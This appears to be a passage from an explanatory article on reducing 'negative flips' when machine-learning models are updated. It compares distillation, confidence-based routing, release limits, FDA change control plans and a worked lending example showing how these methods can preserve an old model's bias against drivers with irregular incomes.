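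| Update and test | Flips repaired, comparing versions | Flips repaired, new version's confidence | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2→2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3→3.1, coding | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1→2, coding | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing the 10 percent at random would have repaired about 10 percent of the flips. Comparing the versions repaired more each time, but we can see from the accuracy figures that sending cases back also undid corrections. The only clear gain was 1.8 points on a test of 164 problems, which is three problems. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing how they performed, so they present the method as a proof of concept. A company that used it would have to choose its signal on separate data for each update.

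### Rules for releasing an update

The simplest way to have fewer reversals is to update less often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) compared retraining schedules for models that forecast many series of numbers at once. When developers retrained less often, forecasts were usually more stable and about as accurate, or slightly more so. Long gaps between retrainings did more harm to estimates of how uncertain the forecasts were. A lender can't assume the same result, because a recession could quickly make an old model wrong. Delaying an update also delays any corrections it contains.

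Businesses that rent a language model can't control its training, but they can often control when they switch versions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered developers fixed versions of their models, as well as names that always pointed to a recent version. A business that uses a fixed version can test its successor before switching. It eventually has to switch, because developers retire old versions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. After that, the business can't use any method that requires running the old version, unless it has a copy of the weights.

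Before a release, the bank can run both versions on current applications while only the old one decides. Adam and colleagues mention that Tesla tests its driving software this way and calls it "shadow mode". Once the bank learns who repaid, it can apply the coin-toss test of Cormier and colleagues to the cases where the two versions disagree. If the new version is right in 59 of 100 such cases, the improvement is unlikely to be luck. With 1,000 such cases, 527 are enough.

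The bank could then refuse to release any version whose negative flips exceed a fixed limit, even if its average accuracy is higher. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar limit when it lets a model decline to answer some questions about images. It uses separate test images to set the threshold for declining, so that the model declines no more than a chosen share of the questions it used to answer correctly.

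American regulation of medical software shows how an organization could agree on such limits in advance. A manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration to review a significant change to a device. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan, which allows the manufacturer to make the planned changes without a new application. The agency's 2024 guidance on AI software recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan that tested only average accuracy could still allow many negative flips, so a hospital would also want it to check that the new version correctly diagnoses the patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly.

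Employees can also review the reversed decisions, which for the bank means 80 files per 1,000. If that is too many, they could begin with the least stable ones. Prastalo and Jablonka found that developers can identify these by training one extra model on a random sample of the same records and noting where its answers differ from the first model's. On all eight chemistry datasets in the comparison, this method predicted which answers would change on retraining better than a single model's uncertainty did. However, reviewing only reversals misses people whom both versions wrongly refuse.

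Finally, the bank can use the new version for new applications without cancelling existing loans or credit limits because of it. This protects people who have already acted on an acceptance and doesn't make any new decision less accurate. Refusals should not stay in force, and the bank can let those applicants apply again.

### An old version with a known bias

These methods all assume that the old version's decisions are worth keeping, but its decision to refuse the taxi drivers with irregular incomes is not. Other lenders' records show that most of these drivers repay. Suppose the old version estimated their chance of repaying at 40 percent, when the true figure is 70 percent. A version retrained freely with those records would estimate 70 percent and accept them. The table shows what the main methods would do instead.

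| Method | Estimate for the drivers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Free retraining | 70% | accept |
| Distillation with s = 0.5 | 55% | accept |
| Distillation with s = 0.8 | 46% | refuse |
| Six times the pull where the old version was right | 49% | refuse |
| Both versions, more confident one decides | 70% | accept |
| Old version decides where the two differ most | 40% | refuse |

Distillation passes on a fraction s of the bias at each update. If each version learns from the one before and s is 0.8, the drivers' estimate rises to 46 percent after one update and 51 percent after two. The bank would therefore refuse them for one more version, although it already had the evidence to accept them. If s is 0.5, the bank accepts them at the first update, but a loan priced by risk would still cost them too much.

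The result for extra weight on correct answers is more surprising, because Yan and colleagues designed that method to avoid copying mistakes. Of 100 drivers, 70 repay and 30 default. The old version refuses them all, so it counts as right about the 30. The training then pulls the estimates for those 30 toward the old 40 percent with a weight of six, and those for the other 70 with a weight of only one. Including the ordinary training loss, the average target is

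[70 × (100 + 40) + 30 × (0 + 6 × 40)] / [70 × 2 + 30 × 7] ≈ 49 percent.

When a biased model refuses loans to a group, it is still right about the members who would have defaulted, so copying the old version's correct answers can also copy its bias. The figure depends on how the developer measures the distance between outputs. This calculation uses the same measure as the distillation example, but Yan and colleagues got their best results with a different one.

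When the more confident version decides, the drivers get their loans, because the new version is 70 percent confident in approving them and the old one is only 60 percent confident in refusing them. If the old version had given them a 20 percent chance, it would have been 80 percent confident in refusing them, and they would still have been refused. The proof by Adam and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns average accuracy over all applicants, which can improve even if a small group gets less accurate decisions.

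Sending cases back to the old version wherever the two versions differ most is the worst choice here. The drivers' estimates change by 30 percentage points because the update corrects a serious error, so the drivers' cases would be among the first sent back to the biased version. Compatible adapters carry a similar risk because they pull the model toward the old version where the model is wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that this could transfer old biases, but they did not test it.

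If the bank knows the cause of the bias, it can exempt the affected cases. Yan and colleagues' formula already gives each case its own weight, so a developer could set the pull to zero for applicants with irregular incomes and keep it for everyone else. It is better to base the exemption on irregular income, which the old version misread, than on occupation, because the same error probably affected people with irregular incomes in other occupations.

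If the bank doesn't know why a decision was reversed, it can again retrain with several seeds. It should usually accept the reversal if nearly all the new models agree on it, and it loses little by keeping the old decision if they split evenly. This would correct the drivers' refusals and still protect Ben.

Retraining can't reveal a bias that the new data share with the old version. Without the other lenders' records, all the new models might refuse the drivers too. A bank without such records could lend small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. It would lose money on some of these loans but learn which of its old refusals were mistakes.
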